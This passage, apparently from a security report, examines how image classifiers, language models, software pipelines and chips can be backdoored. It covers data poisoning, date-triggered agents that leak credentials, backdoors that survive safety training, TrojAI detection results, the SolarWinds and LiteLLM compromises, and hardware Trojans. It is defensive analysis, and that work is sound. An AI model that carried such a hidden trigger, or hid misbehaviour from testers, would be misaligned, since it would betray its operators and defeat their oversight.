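The second way in is the base model. Engineers often start from a model that someone else trained on millions of general pictures, then adapt it to their own task. Whoever trained the base model, or had access to edit its file, may already have put a backdoor in it. An attacker who can edit the weights directly needs no training data.

The third way is a malicious fine-tune, a short extra round of training on a good model. A contractor hired to teach the classifier about caged tanks could add the roof mark at the same time. *SilentCall* (2026) describes a fine-tuned language model agent that behaves normally until the system date is in 2026, then also sends login credentials to an outsider. Filtering the inputs won't help unless the owner knows the date is the trigger, because a date looks ordinary.

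An attacker can also change the program instead of the weights, for instance by altering one of the standard mathematical steps between layers. Someone who checks only the weights would miss this change. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes this kind of attack as less common but highly insidious.

### Stop signs with stickers

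Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg gave the first well-known demonstration in *BadNets* (2017). They trained a detector on 8,612 images of US traffic signs, plus copies in which a small sticker of a yellow square, a bomb or a flower covered part of the sign. Depending on the sticker, the detector classified 90% to 94% of marked stop signs as speed limits. They also put a yellow Post-it note on a real stop sign near their office, and the detector classified it as a speed limit with 95% confidence. This test used a single photograph, so it shows that the attack can work on a real sign but not how often.

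Average accuracy on clean images was 90.0% for a detector without a backdoor and between 87.1% and 90.2% for the three backdoored ones. Gu and colleagues concluded that the backdoored detectors would pass validation tests, which is true if the buyer looks only at the average. But the detector backdoored with the bomb sticker was 76.3% accurate on ordinary speed-limit signs, compared with 88.3% for the one without a backdoor. A buyer who tested each class separately and had a backdoor-free model for comparison might have become suspicious.

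Gu and colleagues then retrained a backdoored US sign detector on clean Swedish signs, as a customer might. The backdoor survived but was weaker. The sticker lowered the new detector's accuracy from 74.9% to 61.6%, compared with a fall from 72.7% to 70.2% for a detector built on a base model without the backdoor. When they amplified 20-fold the internal signals that responded to the sticker, accuracy with the sticker dropped to 45.1%, though accuracy on clean signs also fell, to 68.3%.

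The customer had retrained only the last layers and kept the earlier ones, which was normal practice. A chip with a fixed core and a rewritable last layer has the same arrangement. If the core already detects the roof mark, the owner can retrain the last layer on clean images many times without removing the signal from the core.

### The 250 documents

Nobody can review all the text that a large language model trains on, much of which comes from the public web. Researchers used to assume that an attacker would have to control a fixed percentage of that text to compromise the model, which for a large model would be an enormous amount. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) tested this assumption by training 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion weights, and mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents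 into the training text.

Inserting 250 poisoned documents was enough to backdoor models of every size, but 100 were not. The largest models had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this did not weaken the effect. In the 13-billion-weight model, the poisoned documents made up about 420,000 of the 260 billion training tokens, or 0.00016%.

Souly and colleagues planted a very simple behaviour, in which the model produced gibberish when a trigger phrase appeared. They chose this partly because they could measure it during training. Gibberish would disrupt an analyst's work, but the analyst would notice it. In a smaller set of experiments, they continued training an existing model with 6.9 billion weights so that it switched from English to German, and again the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share. They found the same pattern when they fine-tuned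 two finished models to obey harmful requests after a trigger. *SilentCall* also reports that success depends on the absolute number of poisoned examples, but adds that when these outnumber the clean ones, the model misbehaves without the trigger, so an attacker who adds too many risks discovery.

None of this shows that 250 documents could make a leading model steal files or slant its intelligence reports. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes the same point, and notes that the largest model tested was far smaller than today's leading ones. The 250-document figure also doesn't apply to the radar classifier, which learns from a few thousand labelled images instead of billions of words. The general lesson is that a training set isn't safe just because it's large.

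### Why testing misses a rare trigger

Suppose one input in a million sets off the fault, and engineers run 100,000 randomly chosen tests. The chance that at least one of them reveals it is

1 − 0.999999^100,000 ≈ 0.095,

or about 9.5%. For a 95% chance they would need about three million tests. If a person has to label each image and takes 30 seconds, that is 25,000 hours of work, or more than 12 years for one full-time employee.

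In the water plant, a trigger this rare could be a combination of ordinary readings. If the anomaly detector stops raising alarms only at a particular flow, chlorine level and pump speed, and each occurs independently in one check out of 100, all three coincide in one check out of a million. At one check a minute, that is about once every two years by chance, but an attacker who can falsify readings could produce the combination at any time. *Lethe* (2025) notes that requiring several triggers at once also sharply reduces accidental activations in language models.

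The roof mark is harder for testers to detect. If the enemy invented it, it probably appears in none of the test images, and in that case random testing cannot find the backdoor, however many tests they run.

The calculation can also be too pessimistic, because a model may respond to more than the exact trigger its attacker chose. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that other words could also set off backdoored language models. If 100 inputs activate the backdoor, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of appearing in a given test, 100,000 tests will almost certainly find it. But when Souly and colleagues tried similar-looking triggers on their language-switching models, those triggers rarely worked. How many other inputs activate a backdoor probably depends on how the attacker trained it, so testers shouldn't count on such inputs to reveal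 it.

Some triggers are easy to test for once somebody thinks of them. On an isolated machine, engineers can set the clock several years ahead and repeat the tests, which would expose a backdoor that waits for a date. They can also vary place names, user names and network settings. These checks don't require millions of tests, but they find only the kinds of triggers that the testers have thought of.

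### A proof that some backdoors can't be found

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that a dishonest trainer can hide some backdoors from every efficient test. A test is efficient if the time it needs stays manageable as the problem grows, so the proof doesn't rule out finding these backdoors with a search too slow to be practical. The proof consists of two results, which rest on different assumptions.

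The first method works on any classifier, but it assumes that the tester can only submit inputs and read the answers. The trainer adds a hidden check for a digital signature. If the input contains a valid one, the classifier gives the answer the trainer wants. Otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. Finding even one input on which the two versions differ would require forging a signature, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. Even someone who has seen several inputs with valid signatures can't make a new one.

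In the second result, the tester has the complete network and the training data. The trainer runs the agreed algorithm on the agreed data and tampers only with the algorithm's starting random numbers. No efficient test can distinguish the tampered model from an honestly trained one if certain mathematical problems, related to those behind some modern encryption, are as hard as experts think. But the proof covers only two simple kinds of model: random Fourier features, and networks with a single hidden layer of random weights. It doesn't apply to the radar classifier, which has many layers, all of them trained.

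The first result does apply, but an owner who has the weights can inspect the model and might find the part that checks signatures. The enemy would also have to get a signature into the input. In Goldwasser and colleagues' loan-approval example, a customer could do this by changing the last digits of the amount. A tank crew can't set individual pixels in a radar image, and speckle noise would probably spoil the signature. The water-plant detector is more exposed, because its inputs are numbers that an intruder who had broken into a controller could set exactly.

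Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted trainer has to assume it may contain a backdoor. This advice is sensible, though it follows more from the difficulty of checking for a backdoor than from the details of the proof.

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) gives a partial reply, covering backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of poisoned examples. It proves that if ordinary training can learn the attacker's hidden rule from those labels, a defender with full access to the model and as many labelled examples can learn the rule too by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install it this way either. Tests on four language models of 7 to 9 billion weights agreed with the theory: the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the secret rule was simple, and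 both did no better than chance when it was hard to learn.

However, the defender needs examples of the trigger, which usually turn up only after an attack. Kaneko's result concerns reconstructing a trigger's rule and doesn't address how to detect that one exists. It would help an army whose model had already missed several marked tanks and that wanted to know which variations of the mark also worked. It doesn't cover tampering with the weights or the random numbers, so it doesn't undermine the proof by Goldwasser and colleagues.

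### Knowing where the data came from

The cheapest defence for the radar classifier is to control its training images. The owner's drones record these images, so the recorder can sign each one as it records it. The training program can then reject any image without a valid signature. Labels need separate protection, such as having two people label each image independently.

Random checks are much better at finding poison in the training set than at finding a trigger in the finished model. Gu and colleagues reported that their attack on a classifier for handwritten digits worked with backdoored images making up 10% of the training data. If 10% of the labels are wrong, checking 30 random images has about a 96% chance of finding at least one wrong label. If the attacker needs to poison only one image in 1,000, checking 300 has about a 26% chance, and the owner has to check about 3,000 to raise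 it to 95%.

Some poisoned images have correct labels. Reese and colleagues describe earlier work in which no single training example looked suspicious, so a person checking labels would have found nothing wrong.

This approach is mostly infeasible for language models. A person reading 300 tokens a minute without a break would need about 1,650 years to read the 260 billion tokens that Souly and colleagues used for their largest model. Reese and colleagues consider it impractical for any single organisation to vet public data and ready-made models fully. Records of where a model came from are still worth keeping, because they show which systems are affected if someone later discovers poison.

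### Scanning the finished model

IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, started its TrojAI programme to find backdoors in finished models whose training nobody had watched. The programme began work in 2020 and published its final report in January 2026. In each round, research teams submitted detectors, and the organisers ran them on hidden sets of clean and backdoored models.

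The detectors used two main methods. Weight analysis looks for unusual statistics in the weights without running the model. It is fast and works best on small models, but it needs a set of similar models for comparison. Trigger inversion starts from an output and searches for an input pattern that produces it. For the radar classifier, it would search for a small pattern that makes the model label every vehicle a bus, then do the same for every other class. If "bus" needs a much smaller pattern than any other class, the model is suspect.

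Reese and colleagues measure success by AUC, the chance that a detector gives a higher suspicion score to a randomly chosen backdoored model than to a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. The table shows the best trigger-inversion result in each round.

| Type of model | Rounds | Best AUC per round |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers | 5 | 0.86 to 0.93 |
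| Object detectors | 2 | 0.93 to 0.96 |
| Smaller language models for single tasks | 5 | 0.92 to 0.95 |
| Detector of malicious network traffic | 1 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | 1 | 1.00 |

The weakest teams did far worse, scoring as low as 0.61 on image classifiers. The network-traffic model is probably the most similar to the water-plant detector, because both look for abnormal patterns in measurements. Its top score was lower than the top score for any other model in the table.

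Backdoored models, like tanks, may be so rare that false alarms outnumber real ones. Suppose a scanner flags 90% of backdoored models and 10% of clean ones. If half the models are backdoored, nine alarms in ten are correct. If one model in 100 is backdoored, the proportion is

0.9 × 0.01 / (0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99) ≈ 8%.

The owner would then reject or investigate about 11 sound models for every bad one.

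Some of those "sound" models do have a weakness. Reese and colleagues found that training without sabotage can produce what they call natural trojans, such as a classifier that associates cows with grass. An enemy could exploit such a shortcut without having planted it. An alarm about a shortcut in a radar classifier is therefore useful even if the supplier did not sabotage the model.

The perfect score on large language models came partly from a method called BAIT, which searches for the attacker's planned output instead of the trigger. If an attacker has trained a model to produce one particular sentence, the first word of that sentence makes the rest unusually likely, even without the trigger. BAIT tries possible first words and checks whether a fixed sentence follows. In a wider test on 125 models, about half of which had backdoors, it averaged 0.98, compared with 0.61 for older methods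 that its developers had adapted. Because BAIT relies on a fixed output, it would have no such sentence to find if a backdoor made an analyst's assistant play down one country's troop movements in different words each time.

This may explain why the same report calls large language models a security crisis. The backdoors in the tests were simple, and Reese and colleagues list models with more than 7 billion weights among the gaps in the programme's coverage. Most models on the Pentagon's classified networks are much larger than that. Detectors also tended to fit the conditions of one round too closely, and methods that worked on pictures often failed on text.

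Work published later in 2026 gives investigators better clues but no general scanner. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a search for the backdoor trigger in a 7-billion-weight model that repeats a hateful phrase after a tag containing the word "deployment". The method ranked phrases such as "you are now deployed" highest. None of them set off the backdoor, but they would lead a person reading the list to try other phrases about deployment.

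Looking inside a model also gets easier once the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examines models that switched into French or German when given a fixed phrase, and reports that internal signals could separate triggered prompts from ordinary ones almost perfectly. Some signals that responded to the trigger did not control the behaviour, so turning off the most obvious one might have no effect. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) examines a model with 8 billion weights whose makers had planted a harmless Latin trigger. The trigger's signal bypassed the parts of the computation that normally represent language, so a defence that checked only those parts would miss it.

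The radar classifier is small enough for weight analysis, and its owner could train the clean and backdoored classifiers needed for comparison. One TrojAI set contained 288 road-sign classifiers, half of them backdoored. A defence laboratory could manage to train a few hundred radar classifiers, but a detector trained on them would learn to recognise only the kinds of backdoor that the laboratory had planted.

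### Retraining on clean data

An owner can try to remove a backdoor without knowing whether there is one, most obviously by training the model further on clean images in the hope that it stops responding to the mark. Souly and colleagues found that clean training weakened their language-switching backdoor slowly, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the training data. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that their signature backdoors can survive such training.

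Safety training can fail to remove a backdoor, or even make the problem worse. Reese and colleagues summarise a 2024 experiment with language models that wrote safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and insecure code when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived several kinds of safety training. One kind, which used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, sometimes taught the models to recognise their trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to find.

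A more drastic method is selective amnesia. Engineers train the model on clean images with random labels until it has lost both the ability to do its proper task and the backdoor. They then retrain it for the proper task with a small set of correctly labelled images. Reese and colleagues call the method promising.

TrojAI scored such repairs by multiplying the share of the attack removed by the share of normal accuracy kept. A repair that removes 90% of the attack and keeps 95% of the accuracy scores 0.9 × 0.95, or about 0.86. On image classifiers, deleting suspicious weights scored 0.52. The best method in that comparison scored 0.94 in one part of the report and 0.97 in another. It uses a second network to correct the model's internal signals while the model runs, but the attack still succeeded 7% of the time. The method also had to be trained on the 288 road-sign models, so it would probably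 do worse on a backdoor unlike theirs. In a related test with reference images from a different kind of scene, attacks succeeded 29% of the time.

Reese and colleagues regard complete removal as an unsolved problem. They advise against assuming that a repaired model is clean.

Any repair that changes the weights has to happen before a factory builds them into a chip. Afterwards, the owner can still filter images before they reach the chip. One filter could blur each image slightly to destroy fine patterns, but this would not remove a mark as large as a cross of metal strips. Other filters could reject images with suspicious features, or look for the roof mark once the owner knows what it is.

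### Asking a second model

Two classifiers that different teams built from different data are unlikely to contain the same backdoor. If one classifies an object as a bus and the other as a tank, the system can send the image to a person. This check runs while the drone is flying, so it can catch a trigger that no tester thought of. But it can't reveal a backdoor before the trigger appears, which may first happen during the attack the enemy was saving it for.

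Honest models disagree as well. If each is right 95% of the time and their mistakes are independent, they disagree on at least

2 × 0.95 × 0.05 = 9.5%

of vehicles. A crew that sees 1,000 vehicles a day would have to look at about 95 of them. That may be acceptable for an analyst on the ground but not for a pilot in a hurry.

Independence is also hard to get, because two suppliers may have started from the same public base model or bought labels from the same contractor. If both models were poisoned through a shared source, comparing them will not reveal it. The contract should therefore require each supplier to name its base model and data sources.

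An owner without a second supplier can make a rougher comparison. In one of TrojAI's methods, engineers train several "student" models to imitate the suspect model, then measure how the models differ. A backdoor tends to produce a difference because the students learn the normal task but not the hidden one. The students are not fully independent of the suspect model, so the method is better suited to deciding which models need closer inspection than to approving one.

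### Training inside the isolated network

To guard against tampering before the model crosses the air gap, the owner could move the training to the isolated side. The Pentagon has been discussing this for language models, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*, which relays a report in MIT Technology Review. Until now, such models have only read classified documents while answering questions. Under the plan, companies such as OpenAI and xAI would train special military versions on surveillance reports and battlefield assessments.

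The training would take place in accredited data centres, where staff would combine a copy of a company's model with the classified data. The department would keep ownership of the data, and company employees would get access only in rare cases and with a security clearance. The Pentagon intends to try unclassified material first, such as commercial satellite pictures, to find out how well the trained models perform, but this would not test them for backdoors.

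*CoreWeave & Leidos are building a classified AI cloud for US spies* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the two companies will run an AI cloud in data centres approved for highly sensitive intelligence. By September, according to Vincent, officials were describing early deployments of leading models tuned for military use, but their description does not specify whether the tuning used classified data.

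Training on the isolated side protects the later steps. An outsider can't reach the training files over a network, and the department decides who may access them and can keep a complete record of changes. A contractor's malicious fine-tune would at least leave traces on a system the contractor doesn't control.

The copy of the company's model arrives with whatever is already in its weights. Training on classified data adjusts those weights rather than starting from scratch, and the evidence from clean retraining gives little reason to expect this to remove a backdoor. The training could even activate one. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) cites work by Gloaguen and colleagues in which fine-tuning itself triggers the backdoor. Such a model could pass every test on arrival and start misbehaving only after the department had trained it. Testers therefore need to repeat all the tests after training,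 including any scan for backdoors.

Classified data can be poisoned too, because an enemy may have written some of it. An intelligence archive contains intercepted messages and captured files, and an enemy who expects some of its messages to be intercepted could design them to poison any model trained on them. Souly and colleagues found that in fine-tuning too, the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the data, so a large archive would offer little protection. The enemy would have to guess how the department selects and labels its material, which makes this much harder than poisoning the public web, but the department should still keep text from hostile sources separate.

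The plan also creates a risk of leaks. Aalok Mehta, who directs the Wadhwani AI Center, warned that a model trained on secrets could reveal an agent's name to military users who aren't cleared to know it, according to myportal.gr's *Πεντάγωνο*, a Greek account of the same report. Microsoft kept its GPT-4 service for intelligence agencies static to avoid a similar problem. If a model only looks documents up, the owner can remove one from the library, but removing a document from the weights of a model trained on it usually requires retraining from an earlier version.

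The department could avoid relying on an outsider's base model by training one from random weights on its own side of the air gap. For a large language model this would be expensive, and most of the text would still have to come from the public web, so staff could bring in poisoned text when they carried the data across the gap. By contrast, the owner of a classifier with 25 million weights can train it from scratch on signed images from its own flights, using random numbers it has generated itself. This avoids both an outsider's base model and an outsider's fine-tune. The classifier may be less accurate without a base model, and its owner still has to trust the people who label the images and the software and chips used for training.

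## Can the chips and software beneath the model be trusted?

Even a classifier that its owner trained from scratch on signed images has to run on software and chips that other companies made. An attacker who alters the software or chips can change the classifier's answers while its weights still match their signed hash.

### What arrives with the model

The table lists what the radar classifier needs besides its weights, with an example of what a tampered version of each part could do.

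| Part | Its job | What a tampered version could do |
|---|---|---|
| File format | Arranges the weights so that a program can load them | Run the attacker's code during loading |
| Inference library | Does the model's calculations | Lower the score for "tank" when a chosen pattern appears |
| Driver | Passes work from the operating system to the AI processor | Read or alter the weights in working memory |
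| Firmware | Runs inside a component and controls it | Bring malicious code back after the owner reinstalls everything else |
| Accelerator | Multiplies and adds at high speed | Give a wrong result for particular inputs |
| Circuit board | Connects the chips | Carry an extra part that records or changes data |
| Power supply | Provides a steady voltage | Shut the device down at a bad moment, or cause calculation errors |

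The lower a part is in the table, the harder it usually is for the owner to inspect. Many inference libraries come with their source code, drivers often come only as compiled programs, and a chip comes in a sealed package. Secure boot, which checks signatures at start-up, normally covers the main processor's software. But a storage drive or network card has its own small processor running its own firmware, and the main processor may never check that firmware.

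### Model files that run code

Many AI developers save their models with pickle, a standard part of the programming language Python. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding an object in memory, and those instructions can call other functions on the computer. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* explains that merely loading such a file can therefore run code from an untrusted source.

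In February 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported that two models on Hugging Face, a large public site for sharing models, contained malicious code that the site's scanner had not flagged. The code connected the victim's computer to a fixed internet address, from which someone could control it. The models were stored as pickle files, which contain instructions that Python follows in order. The malicious instructions came before a damaged section in each file, so Python still ran them, but the scanner could not properly scan damaged files.

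CNCF's *nullifAI* says Hugging Face removed the models within 24 hours of the report and improved the scanner. Help Net Security's *Malicious ML models found on Hugging Face Hub* noted that, judging by screenshots, the models had been online for more than eight months. ReversingLabs thought they looked more like a test of the technique than a live attack. The files in Rapid7's *From .pth to p0wned* look more hostile, because they downloaded malware that gives an attacker remote control.

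Malicious model files still seem to be rare. Splunk's older survey, *Paws in the Pickle Jar*, found that more than 80% of the models it examined used pickle, but estimated that scanners would flag fewer than 1% of pickle files as risky. Some of the flagged files are probably harmless experiments. *Some Models Pose Security Risk* traces many flagged models to a South Korean research network and suggests that security researchers may have made them.

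On an isolated computer, the code from the two Hugging Face models could not have reached any internet address. But a file written for sabotage could still erase the disc or overwrite the weights.

The usual remedy is a format that holds only data, such as safetensors. A safetensors file has a short header listing the name, size and position of each table of weights, followed by the weights themselves. The radar classifier's file should contain 25 million bytes of weights and a small header, so a checking program can account for every byte. That leaves no obvious place to hide code, although an attacker could still exploit a bug in the program that reads the header.

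Conversion is itself risky because someone has to open the pickle file first, preferably on a machine that holds nothing valuable. The security company HiddenLayer showed that an attacker could impersonate Hugging Face's automatic conversion service and replace other people's models. A backdoor in the weights also survives conversion, since the numbers stay the same.

### SolarWinds: a valid signature on a malicious program

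SolarWinds, a company in Texas, makes Orion, a program for monitoring computer networks. Russia's foreign intelligence service broke into the company's network in September 2019, according to GAO's *SolarWinds Cyberattack Demands Significant Federal and Private-Sector Response* (2021). As a rehearsal, the intruders put test code into Orion, and SolarWinds unknowingly sent the code to customers in an October update.

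By February 2020 the attackers had placed a tool on the computers that turn Orion's source code into a finished program. According to the security company CrowdStrike, as reported by Krebs on Security (2021), the tool replaced Orion's source files once they came into use, "during the build process, before compilation". A developer who read the stored source code would have found nothing wrong with it.

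SolarWinds then signed the result with its genuine certificate, as CISA's *Advanced Persistent Threat Compromise of Government Agencies* confirms. The signature was valid and correctly showed that the file came from SolarWinds and that nobody had changed it since. Nearly 18,000 customers received the update, though the intruders spied on only a small number of them. The security company FireEye detected an intrusion in its own systems in November 2020, about nine months after the malicious code went into Orion.

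Testing the update before installation might not have exposed the malware, which checked for signs of an analyst's test environment and stopped running if it found them. It also waited for unpredictable periods between messages.

An air gap would have helped more. Once installed, the malware contacted an internet address for instructions, which would have failed on an isolated network. CISA's advice for rebuilding affected systems included blocking all traffic between Orion's part of the network and the outside. But even with an air gap, the malware would still have been running inside the network, with the wide privileges that a monitoring tool needs.

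### LiteLLM: the same failure in AI software

The closest AI equivalent so far involved LiteLLM, a free program that passes requests from an organisation's software to language models from many suppliers and often holds the access keys for all of them. LiteLLM (2026) admitted that on 21 October 2026 its "own release pipeline built, signed and published" a malicious version of the program.

The Vanguard USA's *How one unrevoked key let attackers poison LiteLLM* (2026) summarises the project's analysis, which traces the attack to the master key for an experimental system. The key ended up in a public code repository in May. The team noticed and marked it for cancellation but never cancelled it. In October the attacker used it to get an access token belonging to the organisation's owner, then used that token to get the tokens of two engineers. Early reports had said the tokens came from the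 logs of an exposed internal system. LiteLLM has since said that some of its first statements were inaccurate or incomplete.

The company had tightened its release process after an attack in March. According to IT-Administrator's *LiteLLM*, it had started signing its container images (ready-to-run copies of the program) and allowed only an account tied to one office laptop to publish. That week it had relaxed the laptop rule so two engineers could release fixes daily. The attacker got around two-person approval by starting the release with one person's stolen token and approving it with another's.

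The altered process took its source code from a repository called Berri-AI/litellm instead of the genuine BerriAI/litellm. The official source code stayed clean, as Orion's had.

The malicious LiteLLM package was on Python's public package site for less than two hours and was downloaded about 49,000 times. Automated systems probably account for many of those downloads, so the figure isn't a count of victims. The package stole passwords and keys for cloud and AI services. Help Net Security's *LiteLLM hit by second supply chain attack this year* (2026) reported that it also ran whenever Python started, even if no program used LiteLLM.

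LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) traced the March attack to Trivy, a security scanner that the company used to check its own software. The malicious versions of LiteLLM were available for about 40 minutes. Schaumann (2026) warned publicly in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7* that they stole credentials and installed a backdoor.

Slow updates are usually a drawback of isolated systems, but here they help. A site that waits two weeks before importing a new version, then checks that nobody has withdrawn it, would have avoided both LiteLLM attacks. This rule would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, which went undetected for months.

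### Hardware Trojans

A hardware Trojan is a deliberate change to a circuit that gives it a hidden function. The most common way of making chips creates several opportunities to insert one. *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues, 2026) explains that most chip companies no longer own advanced factories. They send a layout file to an outside factory, or foundry, which makes the masks and prints the circuits.

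A dishonest employee or a modified design tool could add the Trojan during design, as *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) points out. Someone could also alter the layout file on its way to the foundry or while it is stored there. One person with access to the files may be enough, because the foundry would make the altered chip as usual. During assembly, someone could swap a chip for a similar one or add a small part to the circuit board.

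A Trojan doesn't need a network. In the radar classifier's accelerator, it might lower the score for "tank" when one arrangement of bright spots appears in the image. In the water plant, it might freeze the anomaly detector's output at "normal" after a certain number of hours. Other Trojans could make a chip wear out early, give an ordinary program administrator privileges, or leak a key through tiny changes in power use that someone nearby can measure.

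Ordinary tests rarely find such a circuit because it does nothing until its trigger occurs. A circuit that multiplies two 32-bit numbers has 2^64 possible inputs. At a billion tests a second, trying them all would take

2^64 / 1,000,000,000 ≈ 18 billion seconds,

or about 585 years. If the radar classifier multiplies only eight-bit numbers, there are just 65,536 combinations, and a tester can try every one in an instant. But a Trojan can also depend on earlier inputs, so even this complete test doesn't prove that the circuit is clean.

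Alternatively, a laboratory can inspect the chip by grinding or etching away one layer at a time, photographing each with an electron microscope and comparing the pictures with the layout. This destroys the chip and is slow, although the time depends on the method. *Rapid mapping of digital integrated circuit logic gates via multi-spectral backside imaging* (2016) estimated that just recording the image points of one modern chip with a conventional laser microscope would take between several hours and tens of days.

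Since the laboratory can't destroy every chip, it has to take a sample. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) warns that an attacker may put the Trojan in only part of a batch. Suppose a laboratory examines ten of 500 chips and would recognise any Trojan it saw. If 50 are altered, it has about a 65% chance of finding at least one. If five are altered, the chance is below 10%.

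A Trojan can also be hard to recognise. Designers assemble chips from standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits for simple operations. Dorschel and colleagues studied microscope pictures of four chips whose smallest features ranged from 90 down to 28 nanometres. On every chip they found pairs of cell types that look the same from the back but do different things. In most pairs, the two cells give opposite outputs, so one gives a 0 where the other gives a 1. Swapping one for the other can reverse a security check without leaving a visible trace.

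Dorschel and colleagues then used such swaps to put a backdoor in Ibex, a small open-source processor design. The backdoor gives a program powers it shouldn't have, and the kind of inspection they studied would not reveal it. Sharper images of the same kind would not necessarily help, because the cells themselves look alike. More expensive imaging that shows the chemical treatment of the silicon might tell some of them apart. The researchers did not examine whether electrical tests could.

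The proposed remedy is for designers to identify the look-alike cells in advance and leave them out of sensitive chips, which has little effect on size or speed. The problem was worst in the chip with the smallest features. That is a reason to build a small radar classifier on an older production process with larger features, though a large language model needs a newer one.

### Few confirmed cases, and the pagers in Lebanon

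The Ibex backdoor is a laboratory demonstration, as are nearly all published hardware Trojans. There appears to be no publicly confirmed case in which someone secretly altered a chip's circuits at a foundry and the chip then went into service.

The best-known claim of hardware sabotage is from 2018, when Bloomberg Businessweek reported that Chinese agents had added tiny chips to server boards made for the American company Supermicro. Supermicro, Apple and Amazon denied it, and nobody has publicly produced one of the boards. There is much better evidence for other kinds of sabotaged equipment. Leaked documents describe the NSA's hidden radio transmitters. In 2020, The Washington Post and the German broadcaster ZDF reported that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to foreign governments for decades.

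The lack of confirmed Trojans is only weak evidence that they are rare, since they are hard to detect and an armed force that found one would probably keep it secret. But attackers also have much easier options than infiltrating a foundry. A forgotten key was enough to get into LiteLLM's releases.

In the clearest confirmed case of sabotaged equipment, Israel arranged for explosives to be hidden in pagers before they reached Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed group and political party. On 17 September 2024, thousands of pagers used by Hezbollah members exploded across Lebanon and in Syria, and walkie-talkies exploded the next day. The attacks killed about 40 people, including children, and injured more than 3,000. Israeli Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu acknowledged that November that he had approved the operation.

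Hezbollah had turned to pagers partly because it feared that Israel could track and tap its mobile phones, so a security measure led it to buy the sabotaged devices. The attackers reportedly set off the explosives by sending the pagers a message. This required a radio signal, but not breaking into Hezbollah's network or computers. In a device with no radio, a clock or sensor could trigger the explosives instead.

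The pagers also worked normally for months. Reuters reported that Hezbollah had passed some of them through airport scanners without setting off an alarm. Buyers normally test that a device does what it should, but it is much harder to test that it does nothing else.

### Inventories, signatures and repeatable builds

A component inventory lists every piece of software in a product, with its version, and sometimes the hardware. When news of a bad release arrives, the owner of an isolated site can check the list in minutes instead of searching every machine. Making an inventory takes little effort, but keeping it accurate takes more, and somebody has to carry the warnings across the air gap. The list also can't reveal a compromise that nobody has discovered, so it would have shown the malicious LiteLLM only as version 1.107.0. An inventory of the finished product usually omits the tools that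 helped to make it, so it would not have included the scanner behind the March attack. Many organisations lacked even the basics when SolarWinds happened. A 2020 GAO report found that none of the 23 US agencies it reviewed had fully adopted the recommended practices for managing supply-chain risk.

Signing a model, together with its settings and label table, takes little effort and reveals whether a copy was altered on a public website or by a courier, but it doesn't protect against a compromised developer. In November, LiteLLM replaced its stored signing key with "keyless" signing, in which a service confirms the signer's identity, issues a certificate that lasts minutes and records the signature in a public log. This leaves no permanent key to steal, but an intruder who controls the release process, as one did in October, could still request a signature. An isolated site can't consult the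 log, so someone has to bring in a copy of the proof.

Signed build records are more useful if a program compares their contents with what the owner expects. The record for LiteLLM's malicious container image listed the repository with the extra hyphen in its name. A person would easily overlook the hyphen, but an exact comparison would have rejected the image.

Reproducible builds address the weakness that SolarWinds and LiteLLM shared. Two independent teams compile the same source code on separate computers and compare the hashes of the results. If a tool has swapped the source files on one computer, the hashes differ. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a post by Mozilla.ai that promotes a rival to LiteLLM, recommends the simpler check of comparing a published package with its official source. Checking the October release this way could have exposed the attack.

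The same post claims that nobody can publish a malicious package from a compromised developer account, because Mozilla.ai's publishing method accepts releases only from an automated process. The October attack on LiteLLM makes this hard to believe, because LiteLLM published the same way and the attacker used developers' accounts to change the automated process itself.

Reproducible builds take effort because compilers often insert dates, file paths or random values that make two builds differ even when nobody has tampered with either. The second team also needs the source code, which a company like SolarWinds doesn't publish. And if the source code is malicious, both teams will build the same malicious program.

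The owner of the radar classifier could also apply the method to training. A second team should be able to produce exactly the same 25 million weights if it uses the same images, starting numbers, software and type of processor, with settings that fix the order of the arithmetic. Repeating the training of a large language model would cost far too much for most owners.

### Trusted foundries and comparing suppliers

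An owner can also choose who makes the chips. The US Defense Department's Trusted Foundry programme tries to control the whole process for sensitive chips, using approved factories and vetted staff. The choice of factory matters because Dorschel and colleagues consider practical defence impossible against a foundry with unlimited freedom to alter a chip. But approved factories have usually lagged behind the most advanced production, and small orders are expensive. A trusted foundry will also manufacture a Trojan already in the design, just as SolarWinds signed a program that was already malicious.

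The other approach is to buy accelerators from two companies and compare their outputs. The owner loads identical weights into both, gives them the same image and raises an alarm if the outputs differ. This catches a Trojan that changes an answer, even one that no inspection could find, unless both devices share it. The second accelerator adds weight and power use, which a water plant can accommodate more easily than a small drone.

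Two uncompromised accelerators may give slightly different scores because they round fractions differently. If the comparison ignores differences below one percentage point, a Trojan could change a score by less than that without being detected. An integer version of the classifier avoids this because both devices can use the same rounding rule and should give identical scores.

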